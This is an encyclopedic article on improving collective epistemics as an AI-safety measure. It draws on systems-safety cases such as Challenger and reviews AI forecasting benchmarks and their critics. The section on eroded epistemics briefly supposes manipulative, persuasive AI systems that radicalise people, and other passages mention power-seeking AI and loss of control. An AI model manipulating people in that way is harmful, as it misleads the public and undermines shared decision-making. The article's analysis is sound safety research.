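# Improving collective epistemics as a safeguard against AI catastrophe

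## The claim and its background in systems safety

Improving collective epistemics is a proposed way to make advanced artificial intelligence less dangerous by helping the people who govern it judge better. "Epistemics" means how well a person or group forms beliefs, weighs evidence and estimates what is likely. The proposal's reasoning is that whether a powerful technology ends in disaster depends partly on the people who build, regulate and command it, who often decide in a hurry on poor information. Software that gave them better forecasts and advice might help them make fewer catastrophic mistakes.

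*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) makes the proposal in one short appendix entry, with no experiment to support it. The paper is a guide to help machine-learning researchers assess how their projects affect existential risk (x-risk), meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. The entry concerns political leaders, but "collective epistemics" covers more people. The paper also refers to "leadership epistemics", which covers the leaders of any organisation and the organisation's shared intelligence, and "eroded epistemics", which is a problem for humanity as a whole. A tool that helps a president may do nothing for a regulator or a voter, so it matters which group a given argument is about.

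The claim depends mostly on a premise from outside AI, that bad judgement by leaders is one of the causes of accidents. Hendrycks and Mazeika took this premise from systems safety, the engineering tradition that treats safety as a property of the whole system of people, organisations and machines.

### Accidents without a root cause

Accident investigators have traditionally worked backwards from an accident to its "root cause", the first thing that went wrong. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that investigators can always add an earlier event, so the root cause is only the event at which they chose to stop, and that investigators who want to blame someone will stop when they reach a person they can blame.

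Leveson's example is the airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot wanted a radio beacon named Rozo and typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon near Bogotá and turned the aircraft towards mountains. Leveson gives seven explanations for this error. They include a pilot who did not check the new course, charts that used a different code from the computer, an airline that had not warned its crews about duplicate codes, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each fully explains what happened. Which one an investigator picks depends more on the investigator than on the crash, and preventing the next crash requires addressing all seven.

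The 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, shows how a system can become dangerous over time without anyone deciding to make it so. A maintenance worker left out a disk while washing a pipe. But over the preceding years managers had cut the refrigeration, postponed maintenance and shrunk the workforce. Leveson argues that, with the plant in that state, some other slip would have set off the disaster if this one had not. A feedback loop, in which an outcome changes the conditions that produced it, often drives this kind of drift. Each month without an accident makes further cost-cutting look harmless.

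Accidents can also happen when nothing breaks. At an English chemical works, programmers had set the control computer to sound an alarm and leave every setting unchanged if it received any fault signal. A low-oil warning arrived just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer held the flow at a low rate, as specified, and the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air, even though every part had worked. Such accidents support the claim that safety is an "emergent" property, one that exists only in the interaction of the parts. An engineer can test a valve to find out how reliable it is, but asking whether it is safe makes no sense without knowing what it is connected to.

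After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that this kind of interaction makes accidents inevitable, or "normal", in some technologies. These technologies combine complex interactions with tight coupling, which means that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can understand it. He argued that extra safety devices only add complexity. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) agree that complexity raises risk but reject the claim that accidents are inevitable. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft in his worst category, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash, while oil refineries, which he rated as safer, have many accidents. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky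 into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake.

This dispute matters to the proposal about epistemics because wiser leaders could do little except refuse to use a technology if disaster were built into it, but if risk depends on particular choices of design and management, as Leveson and colleagues hold, then those choices are worth improving. Hendrycks and Mazeika draw on both camps. They cite the physician Richard Cook's 1998 essay "How Complex Systems Fail" for the practical advice to ask how various factors contributed to a failure rather than look for a single cause. Leveson (2026) continues the argument in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writing that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about causes that are no longer complete.

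### Leaders as part of the control system

Leveson replaces the chain of events with a control structure. Legislatures at the top pass laws, regulators turn the laws into rules, company managers turn the rules into policies, standards and budgets, and operators run the equipment under all of these. Each level constrains the one below. Information has to travel back up, as incident reports, risk assessments and audits, so that each level can tell whether its constraints are working. An accident happens when the structure fails to enforce a constraint needed for safety.

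Every controller in such a structure, human or automatic, needs a model of what it controls. For a person, this is a mental model. Leveson and colleagues write that accidents frequently come from a mismatch between the model and reality. In one of their examples, the Mars Polar Lander's software registered sensor noise as touchdown and shut off the descent engine too early. In another, a health minister who has received no reports of bad water believes the town's water is fine and makes decisions accordingly.

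In this engineering theory, a minister's false belief is the same kind of flaw as a lander's false reading, so epistemics falls within its scope. The remedy for both is better information or a better way of interpreting it. Hendrycks and Mazeika reproduce a simplified version of Leveson's diagram and list leadership epistemics among the "systemic factors" that make failures more or less likely. The others include safety culture, competitive pressure, the resources of safety teams and the cost of safety features. They define leadership epistemics as the awareness, prudence or wisdom of leaders, or the quality of an organisation's collective intelligence.

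### The Challenger disaster

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, where rubber O-rings should have sealed a small gap. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers to investigate. One member, the physicist Richard Feynman, wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which compared what different people at NASA had believed about the danger.

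Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Management put it at 1 in 100,000, a rate at which NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose one vehicle. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines", where a success probability of *p* corresponds to *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines. On that scale, the engineers' estimate is about two nines and management's is five.

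The flight record supported the engineers. Solid-fuel rockets had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought the failure rate might be 1 in 50 for mature designs and perhaps slightly better than 1 in 100 with special care. These rates were per rocket, and the shuttle carried two. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle had a crew, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

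The split between engineers and managers was less clear for the shuttle's main engines, because technical knowledge alone did not produce a sober estimate. NASA's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure, and the managers above them estimated 1 in 100,000. But engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, while an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

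Feynman traced the managers' confidence to how they interpreted past success. Boosters had come back from earlier flights with eroded O-rings, but because those flights had landed safely, reviewers took them as evidence that erosion was tolerable. On one flight the erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and officials described this as "a safety factor of three". Feynman answered that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load, there is no safety factor, because the design did not allow for any crack. Feedback from past flights made safety judgments worse, since each lucky flight loosened the standard for the next.

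Other information never reached senior officials. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* that NASA had classed the O-rings since 1982 as parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle and which had no back-up. After erosion in 1985, the booster project manager placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it six times in a row. The senior officials who approved the final flight knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. On the eve of the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, argued for delay. The company first advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and the forecast was about 26. Thiokol's management then reversed its position, and a project manager at Marshall decided not to report the matter to superiors. The commission's *The Silent Safety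 Program* records that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to that discussion. The commission judged it "highly unlikely" that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

That judgement is about as direct as evidence for leadership epistemics as a cause gets, since it implies that better-informed leaders would not have launched the same rocket in the same weather. It is still a counterfactual, and the commission's reading, which centres on bad communication, is not the only one. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of a "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually redefined an anomaly as normal. If she is right, more facts would have helped less, because the organisation had already changed how it interpreted them. Nor would anyone in systems safety call the managers' beliefs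 the sole cause, since the trouble began with a badly designed joint.

The case also supports the diagnosis more strongly than the remedy. NASA's engineers had already made a good forecast, but it didn't reach the people above them who needed it. A machine's forecast in 1986 might not have reached them either. Feynman further suggested that managers may have quoted 1 in 100,000 to reassure the government and keep NASA's funding. If so, better evidence would have made little difference, because the managers had a reason not to use it.

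### The risk equation and the four research areas

To connect this way of thinking to AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika use a formula from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, measured by how severe and how common it is. Exposure is how much people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how badly that contact harms them. A chemical company can lower the risk of a leak by using milder chemicals, which reduces the hazard, by building far from towns, which reduces exposure, or by giving its workers protective clothing, which reduces their vulnerability. The authors call the equation notional. The multiplication sign only means that the terms interact, and the equation is not meant for numerical calculation.

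An extended version divides the product by "ability to cope", meaning the capacity to recover afterwards. The authors write that this capacity might be zero if people lost control of a very capable AI system, which would make the risk unlimited. They therefore think prevention matters much more here than in ordinary engineering, where a company can learn from its first accident.

They then sort AI safety research into four areas by the terms it affects. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual events, which lowers vulnerability. Monitoring research detects misuse and hidden behaviour, which lowers exposure. Alignment research tries to give AI systems goals that are not dangerous, which reduces the hazard in the system itself. Systemic safety research addresses the setting in which people build and use AI, and can affect all three terms. Its three projects are machine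 learning for cyberdefence, AI systems that cooperate, and machine learning for better epistemics.

Work of the last kind has what the authors call diffuse influence, which acts through the wider organisation or society and never blocks a particular failure. They account for such influence in the x-risk sheet, a 15-item questionnaire on which researchers state how their work bears on existential risk. Researchers list the hazards or failures their work affects directly in one item, and the contributing factors it affects indirectly in the next. Other items cover whether the work will hold up in practice and whether it also speeds up AI in general, a side effect known as a capabilities externality.

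Hendrycks and Mazeika draw on Leveson to defend diffuse effects. They argue that demanding a direct link between a project and a failure assumes that causation is linear. They have a point, but one could claim a diffuse effect on existential risk for almost any improvement in public life. Their own sheet limits such claims somewhat, because it includes a question about whether an approach depends strongly on human reliability. They explain the question with the maxim that any system which depends on human reliability is unreliable. An advisory tool would do poorly on that item because it works only if a human leader listens to it.

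### The proposal in appendix B.11

The entry "ML for Improving Epistemics" defines the area as using machine learning (ML) to improve the epistemics and decision-making of political leaders. The authors call the area tentative. They would consider it a less fruitful way to improve safety if the work could not avoid making AI more capable in general.

The authors are motivated by crises, meaning high-stakes situations in which leaders have little foresight, passions run high, and decisions come so fast that people fall back on gut reactions. Humans are then liable to egregious errors. They write that the world has historically come closest to global catastrophe in these situations, and give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came near to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They do not analyse the crisis or say which error better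 advice would have corrected. The argument would be stronger with a worked case of the kind Feynman provides.

The entry describes three hypothetical tools. One would forecast geopolitical events better than any human, another would brainstorm considerations that might prove crucial to a leader's decision, and a third would point out inconsistencies in the leader's thinking. A forecast can be scored once the outcome is known, but it is much harder to judge whether a list of considerations was good. A leader may also not welcome having inconsistencies pointed out.

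Better judgement is then supposed to lower existential risk by three routes. In one, leaders misjudge each other less, so there should be less conflict and turbulence, and less pressure to build AI weapons. According to the paper's entry on cyberdefence, conflict between great powers gives states a reason to search for devastating new weapons, and that search makes both weaponised AI and power-seeking AI more likely. This route has the most steps, and each of them can fail. For example, leaders may fight because their interests clash, even if neither side misjudges the other.

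Another route is resistance to persuasive AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika use "eroded epistemics" to mean a loss of rationality across humanity, caused by a flood of misinformation or by highly persuasive and manipulative AI systems. They describe disinformation campaigns tailored to each individual and machine-made arguments that inflame crowds, which together could radicalise people, undermine collective decisions and destroy any shared understanding of reality. They write that machine learning for epistemics can "directly counteract this failure mode". This claims more than the entry supports, because the failure affects whole societies while the proposed tools are meant for political leaders. A well-advised leader might resist manipulation and still govern a misled public.

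The last route is the most general. Future technology will give leaders immense power, and better judgement would help them use it prudently. The authors quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's warning about a civilisation that accumulates power without wisdom. This route would matter even without a crisis, because it would also cover slow decisions, such as how to regulate AI companies or whether to put a new system in charge of weapons. It is also the vaguest of the three, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it.

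### The 2021 version and its nuclear argument

The idea appeared a year before the appendix, in Section 5.2 of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues. They start by observing that reliable AI systems will not ensure safety if the institutions steering them make bad decisions. As evidence, they cite nuclear weapons, a dependable technology that became especially unsafe during the Cold War, when misunderstanding and political turbulence led to several close calls.

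Like Leveson's valve, a nuclear bomb can be reliable while the larger system of bombs, alarms and frightened governments is unsafe. Leveson and colleagues say that the political scientist Scott Sagan's collection of near-misses in handling nuclear weapons can be read as a story of luck or of robust defences. The Cold War's political close calls are similarly ambiguous, because misjudgement increased the danger but somebody's judgement, or chance, prevented disaster each time.

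The 2021 paper is more specific than its successor about the tools, and it includes military command centres among the users. It expects machine forecasters to combine more information than people can, to work faster and to be nonpartisan. Forecasting alone would not be enough, it explains, because a forecast refines the estimate of a risk already defined. An advisory system would look for risks that nobody has asked about, by retrieving similar past situations, supplying base rates (how often such things usually happen) and suggesting options or trade-offs that a leader had missed. The paper calls the whole approach speculative and says policy and governance work will be integral to safe deployment.

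That paper largely omits existential risk by design. In a companion post, the fifth in the series Pragmatic AI Safety, Hendrycks and a co-author explain that the 2021 paper was written for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of the subject. The post covers the same research areas but gives existential risk as the reason for pursuing them, in wording close to that of appendix B.11, and lists criticisms of each area. The only work in progress it reports under epistemics is their own group's effort to build benchmarks for forecasting geopolitical events, which led to the Autocast dataset.

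## How well AI systems forecast world events

Researchers have tested one of the tools that appendix B.11 imagines, the machine forecaster. They usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance:

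- If it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. Brier scores are only comparable between forecasters who answered the same questions, since easy questions give everyone a low score. A single surprise can also change an average a lot. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) scored 16 races while Alaska was still too close to call. It was published by Good Judgment, a company that sells the predictions of "superforecasters", people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. If the Democrat won Alaska, the superforecasters would average 0.086 and the betting market Polymarket 0.101, a gap of 0.015. If the Republican won, the averages would be 0.108 and 0.130, so that one race could change each average by more than 0.015.

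### Autocast

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, June 2022) introduced Autocast, a forecasting benchmark from Hendrycks's group. It contains 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments, such as how many vacancies would arise on the US Supreme Court in 2021. It also includes the human participants' collective prediction for each day a question was open.

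Testing a forecaster on past events, called backtesting or retrodiction, gives immediate results, but a model's training data may include the outcomes. Zou and colleagues therefore trained their models on older questions and tested them on questions that resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022. They also built an archive of more than 200 gigabytes of news, sorted by publication date, so that they could give a model only articles published before a question closed.

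Their most accurate system on true/false questions first searched this archive for articles whose words matched the question. A second program re-ranked the results. Then T5, a language model that the researchers had trained to answer questions using articles, read the first few hundred words of each of the top ten. Another version read one article for each day the question was open. It learned from the crowd's daily forecasts as well as the final outcome, because changes in those forecasts show how a sensible forecaster reacts to news.

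The best model answered 65.4% of the true/false questions correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing and 92.4% for the human crowd. On multiple-choice questions, the best model scored 36.9% and the crowd 81.0%. News articles helped, since T5 without them scored only about 60% on true/false questions. The crowd's score comes from its last forecast before each question closed, when the answer was sometimes nearly obvious, so 92.4% overstates how well people can forecast well in advance. But the models had access to news up to the same point and still did far worse.

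### FiveThirtyNine and its critics

Two years later, some of the same researchers, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, announced that the gap had closed. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced FiveThirtyNine, a bot from the Center for AI Safety, the research nonprofit that Hendrycks directs. The bot was OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search and a carefully written prompt. It searched for news, summarised the facts, weighed reasons for and against, adjusted for the negative and sensational slant of news coverage, and gave a probability.

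The test used 177 past questions from Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteer forecasters. FiveThirtyNine reached 87.7% accuracy and the Metaculus crowd 87.0%. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of the field by Metaculus, gives the Brier scores:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| FiveThirtyNine, unadjusted | 0.0999 |
| Metaculus crowd | 0.0952 |
| FiveThirtyNine, recalibrated | 0.0934 |

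Recalibration fits a curve that corrects a forecaster's habitual over- or underconfidence. The bot beat the crowd only after this step, and FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, objected that the crowd's forecasts had not been recalibrated too. FutureSearch disclosed that such a simple bot, if it were superhuman, would make much of the company's own work obsolete. The objection is correct but makes little difference, because the bot's score was less than 0.005 away from the crowd's with or without recalibration. Danny Halawi and colleagues treated 0.02 as a large margin in an earlier forecasting paper. If the scores were sound, they would still show a cheap bot performing about as well as a crowd.

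The more damaging objection was that the scores were unsound. Halawi ran the bot's published code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, which put the bot about halfway between the crowd and someone who always answers 50%. Halawi posted this informal check on social media, but it used more questions than the original test. Halawi also found that GPT-4o could name the Speaker of the US House elected in late October 2023, the subject of a Metaculus question. The authors had assumed that the model's knowledge cutoff was that month.

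Another critic searched the web for an Israeli attack on Iran, which Phan and colleagues had used as their example question, and limited the results to pages from before October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022, but the article included updates from April 2024, after Iran and Israel had exchanged strikes.

Phan and colleagues had addressed some of these points in their announcement. They used "superhuman" to mean roughly as accurate as a crowd, and did not claim that the bot was better than humans in every respect. They conceded that it did poorly on very recent events and that its probabilities were sometimes inconsistent. They had also restricted its searches by date and filtered out articles that obviously contained later information. None of this explains why the bot did so much worse on Halawi's questions.

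### How answers leak into backtests

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why date filters are hard to get right. Web pages change without changing their publication date, and old articles appear beside new comments and sidebars. Even when every page is old, a present-day search engine ranks the results. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, a year before the Covid-19 pandemic, and found the Wuhan Institute of Virology prominent in the results. A model that reads those results gets a hint about the future that no single page contains.

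The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose that in 2025 a researcher tests a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is 2025 can infer that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not have been settled yet. At least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's own earlier dataset had this kind of flaw.

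A model's official "knowledge cutoff" doesn't guarantee that it has no information about later events. GPT-4o normally said it had no information about events after October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. They add that the model might have guessed the date, since newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October. According to work cited in *AI forecasting in 2026*, asking a model to ignore information it has doesn't help much either.

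Paleka and colleagues suggest remedies including a fixed archive of dated pages and a simple search method that uses no information about later events. Autocast already had such an archive, and the first stage of its search only matched words. FiveThirtyNine lost much of that protection by searching the live web instead.

### Parity on ForecastBench

The surest way to prevent leakage is to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait for the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with ForecastBench, an ongoing competition in which half the questions come from data series, such as share prices or counts of armed clashes, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Its trend line from October 2025 had pointed to parity in November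 2026, so parity likely came about four months early.

The leading system, Cassi AI's, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material on each, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. The data therefore do not reliably distinguish these systems from the superforecasters, though this does not establish that they are equally accurate. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which no AI had done before. The Forecasting Research Institute had considered those questions the better test of judgement because they often concern one-off events for which there is little data.

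Good Judgment objected within days in *Not So Fast*. The company has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but most of its points are about facts that anyone can check. The human forecasts in the comparison come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally work in teams and revise as news comes in, and earlier trials found that teams do better. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute adjusts statistically for difficulty, a method it admits becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also thinks the answers are too easy to look up. For example, one "market" question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

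The remaining criticism is that forecasting systems can copy the market. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for each market question, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In August, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) tested in *The Copier Line* whether 527 entries had improved on the market price. Dominus found that 442 of them did significantly worse than if they had submitted the price unchanged, and none demonstrably did better after allowing for the number of entries tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

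The superforecasters had also seen the market price, and some cited it in their reasoning. Both sides therefore started with the same help and added a similar, small amount to it, so the copying objection does little to weaken the claim of parity. It is a stronger reason to doubt that ForecastBench measures independent foresight. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the institute's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored about 71. Those models had no news search, so their scores are little guide to Cassi's system, but a government in a secret crisis would have no market price to start from.

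Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s, and the Federal Reserve cut rates. This is thin evidence, because the Federal Reserve has only about eight scheduled meetings a year and anyone who says 100% and turns out to be right will beat a more cautious forecaster.

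The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would address the oldest part of the baseline problem. The blogger Scott Alexander still cited the July comparison as his evidence from ForecastBench when he surveyed the field in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (19 November 2026).

### Bots against professionals at Metaculus

Metaculus runs a more recent comparison called FutureEval. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answer a sample of the questions that bots answer in the same season. The bots cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on other questions and combines their forecasts into a team forecast. It combines the professionals' forecasts in the same way.

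When a yes/no question resolves "yes", the bot team scores 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* is the bots' probability and *p* is the professionals'. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If the bots' forecast was 60% and the professionals' was 70%, the bots would score about −15.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
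| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically assigned about 18% less probability to the actual outcome than the professionals did. At −0.26, the shortfall is well under 1%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that neither the summer gap (p = 0.935) nor the improvement since spring was statistically significant. The change since 2025 is much clearer. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score, which excludes a deficit anywhere near as large as the old one. Good Judgment's July statement that the professionals had won every season "by a large margin" relied on results from before this change.

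Individual professionals still have an edge. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the professionals had three days for each question, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half and could have had slightly later news. The spring comparison also used only 99 questions, all about events at most a few months away, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

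The Metaculus Cup, an open contest in which people and bots forecast the same questions, provides similar evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in spring 2026 humans took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He compares the Cup to an exhibition match, and with about fifty questions a season, many of the places must depend on luck. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

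These results suggest that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-range questions with clear answers and plenty of public information. Most of these systems are specialised, and Alexander puts general-purpose models about six months behind them. Neither competition provides much evidence about how well AI systems forecast rare catastrophes or the effects of a particular decision.

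### Capabilities externalities and the stopping rule

When Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed this area, they said safety researchers should drop it if its capabilities externalities proved hard to avoid. One reason for hope was that forecasting skill in people is only loosely linked to IQ, so researchers might be able to improve a machine's judgement without making it much more intelligent.

Metaculus's experience with bots seems to weaken that argument. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that, over the first four seasons, the biggest difference between good and bad bots was whether they used a frontier model, one of the most capable available. Simple bots built on frontier models finished in the top five, and clever prompts could not bring a weaker model up to their level.

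Scaffolding is the software around a model that handles searching, repeated forecasts and corrections. It began to make a clear difference to bots' scores only once nearly all of them used a frontier model. In autumn 2025, the five best scaffolded bots beat the plain version of their model by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so good scaffolding was worth around nine months of model progress. Metaculus' *FutureEval* adds that scaffolding has this benefit "only on top of the right model". Scaffolding may matter more now, since the best plain bot ranked second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

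These findings weaken the analogy with IQ. People who enter forecasting tournaments probably differ much less in general ability than successive generations of AI models do, so a loose link between ability and forecasting skill in people is weak evidence about AI. General ability has clearly mattered a great deal for how well AI models forecast.

Metaculus found that more capable models make better forecasters, but the stopping rule is about whether work on forecasting makes models more capable, which a ranking of bots can't show. The answer probably depends on the kind of work. Recalibrating a forecast, or capping it so that it never reaches 99.9%, changes only the final number and doesn't help a model write code or design a virus. Better automated searching would help almost any AI agent.

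Training is the hardest case to judge. The forecasting company Mantic used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train a freely available model on forecasting questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the model's score in backtests rose from 38.6 to 45.8, matching Google's much stronger Gemini 3 Pro. To apply the stopping rule, someone would need to test such a model on unrelated tasks before and after training. Hendrycks and Mazeika would have reason to stop if the model improved on those tasks too, while a gain only in forecasting would support their position.

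The same evidence gives reason to doubt that safety researchers can add much to AI forecasting, even if the side effects are small. AI companies are already improving forecasting by building better general models, and many other people are working on the scaffolding. Hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in Metaculus's spring tournament.

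## How forecasts reach decisions, and what can go wrong

An accurate forecast affects a decision only if someone asks a question that bears on the decision, the answer shows what each option would lead to, and a leader hears the answer, understands it and acts on it. The competitions in which AI systems have matched the best human forecasters don't test any of these steps, because the organisers choose the questions and nobody has to act on the answers.

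### Conditional forecasts

Most questions in forecasting competitions are about whether something will happen. A leader choosing between options needs a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if something else happens first. Conditional forecasts are easy to misread. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives the example of a policymaker deciding whether to back a law that would pause the training of the most advanced AI models. The company asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The answer was 62% if the United States passed the law before the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not.

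The forecast chance of disaster is about eight times as high with the pause as without it, but this doesn't necessarily mean the pause raises the risk. Opus 5 put the chance of the law passing at only 1.5%, explaining that Congress would be unlikely to pass such a law except after a great shock. The shock would account for both the law and the damage. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a shock, and Congress passes the law after half of all shocks and never otherwise. Suppose also that the law cuts the chance of disaster after a shock from 80% to 62%, and that the chance without a shock is 7%. A perfect forecaster would still report a 62% chance of disaster with the law and 8% without it, even though the law reduces the risk.

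*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses standard notation to distinguish two probabilities. P(Y | X) is the chance of Y in worlds where X happens, for whatever reason. P(Y | do(X)) is the chance of Y if someone steps in and makes X happen. A leader deciding whether to do X needs the second probability.

Ordinary forecasting competitions can't score a forecast of a policy's effect, because nobody can observe what happens both with and without the policy. If Congress rejects an AI pause, nobody finds out what the pause would have done. *Forecasting the way I think about it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that asking forecasters to "hold all else equal" doesn't help, because a policy never passes without something else changing too.

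FutureSearch now sells a tool that tries to avoid the problem by instructing the AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker, treat each option as a separate hypothetical, and include other people's reactions. The company says this works only when one person is deciding, supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A bill in Congress fails most of these conditions, and FutureSearch admits that it has not fixed its own example. A president deciding whether to order a strike comes much closer to meeting them, so the method may suit the crises that worry Hendrycks and Mazeika better than it suits legislation. But the evidence for it is thin. FutureSearch judges from the tool's reasoning that it works about as well as a great human forecaster, and offers no test of the causal forecasts themselves.

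Alexander describes a more laborious method, in which an AI system forecasts every combination of the relevant background conditions and then compares the cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes/no conditions would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast. At least one company is trying something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

### Testing causal forecasts

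Randomised trials show what happens both with and without a policy, because they include a control group. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave AI models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked them to forecast the results. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers that came out after its training data ended. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which would be less than one point on an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points.

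Most policies in such trials have small effects, so even a forecaster who always predicts no effect would make small errors. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was about half that forecaster's, at 0.021 against 0.040. This shows real skill, which a regulator considering a school phone ban could use. It is much weaker evidence that the model can forecast the effects of ultimatums or arms treaties, which nobody can test in randomised trials.

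To study rivalry between states, researchers have used Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations expand, trade and fight. They can save a game, change one thing and play on from both versions. In Lee and colleagues' small pilots, the change was either a new form of government or 500 extra gold. All nine models made more accurate forecasts on average when told about the change.

A larger test went worse. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, asked eleven models to predict how much various changes would alter the game. Their main measure compares the total error with the total size of the real effects:

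Score = 1 − (sum of errors ÷ sum of real effects)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. If a change really adds 10 cities and a model predicts 25, the error is 15 and the score is −0.5. In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, and nine scored below −0.3. Most predicted the direction of a change's effect better than chance, but they badly misjudged its size. They also moved their forecasts about as much for placebo changes, which had little or no relevant effect, as for real ones.

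Li and colleagues then gave GPT-5.6 Sol a manual of the game's rules and regularities and some software tools. Its score rose from −0.60 to 0.13, so much of its earlier poor performance probably came from lacking information about how the game works. That is encouraging for subjects people understand well, but no such manual exists for a rival government. Newer models may also do better, since neither Opus 5 nor Sol is its developer's latest model.

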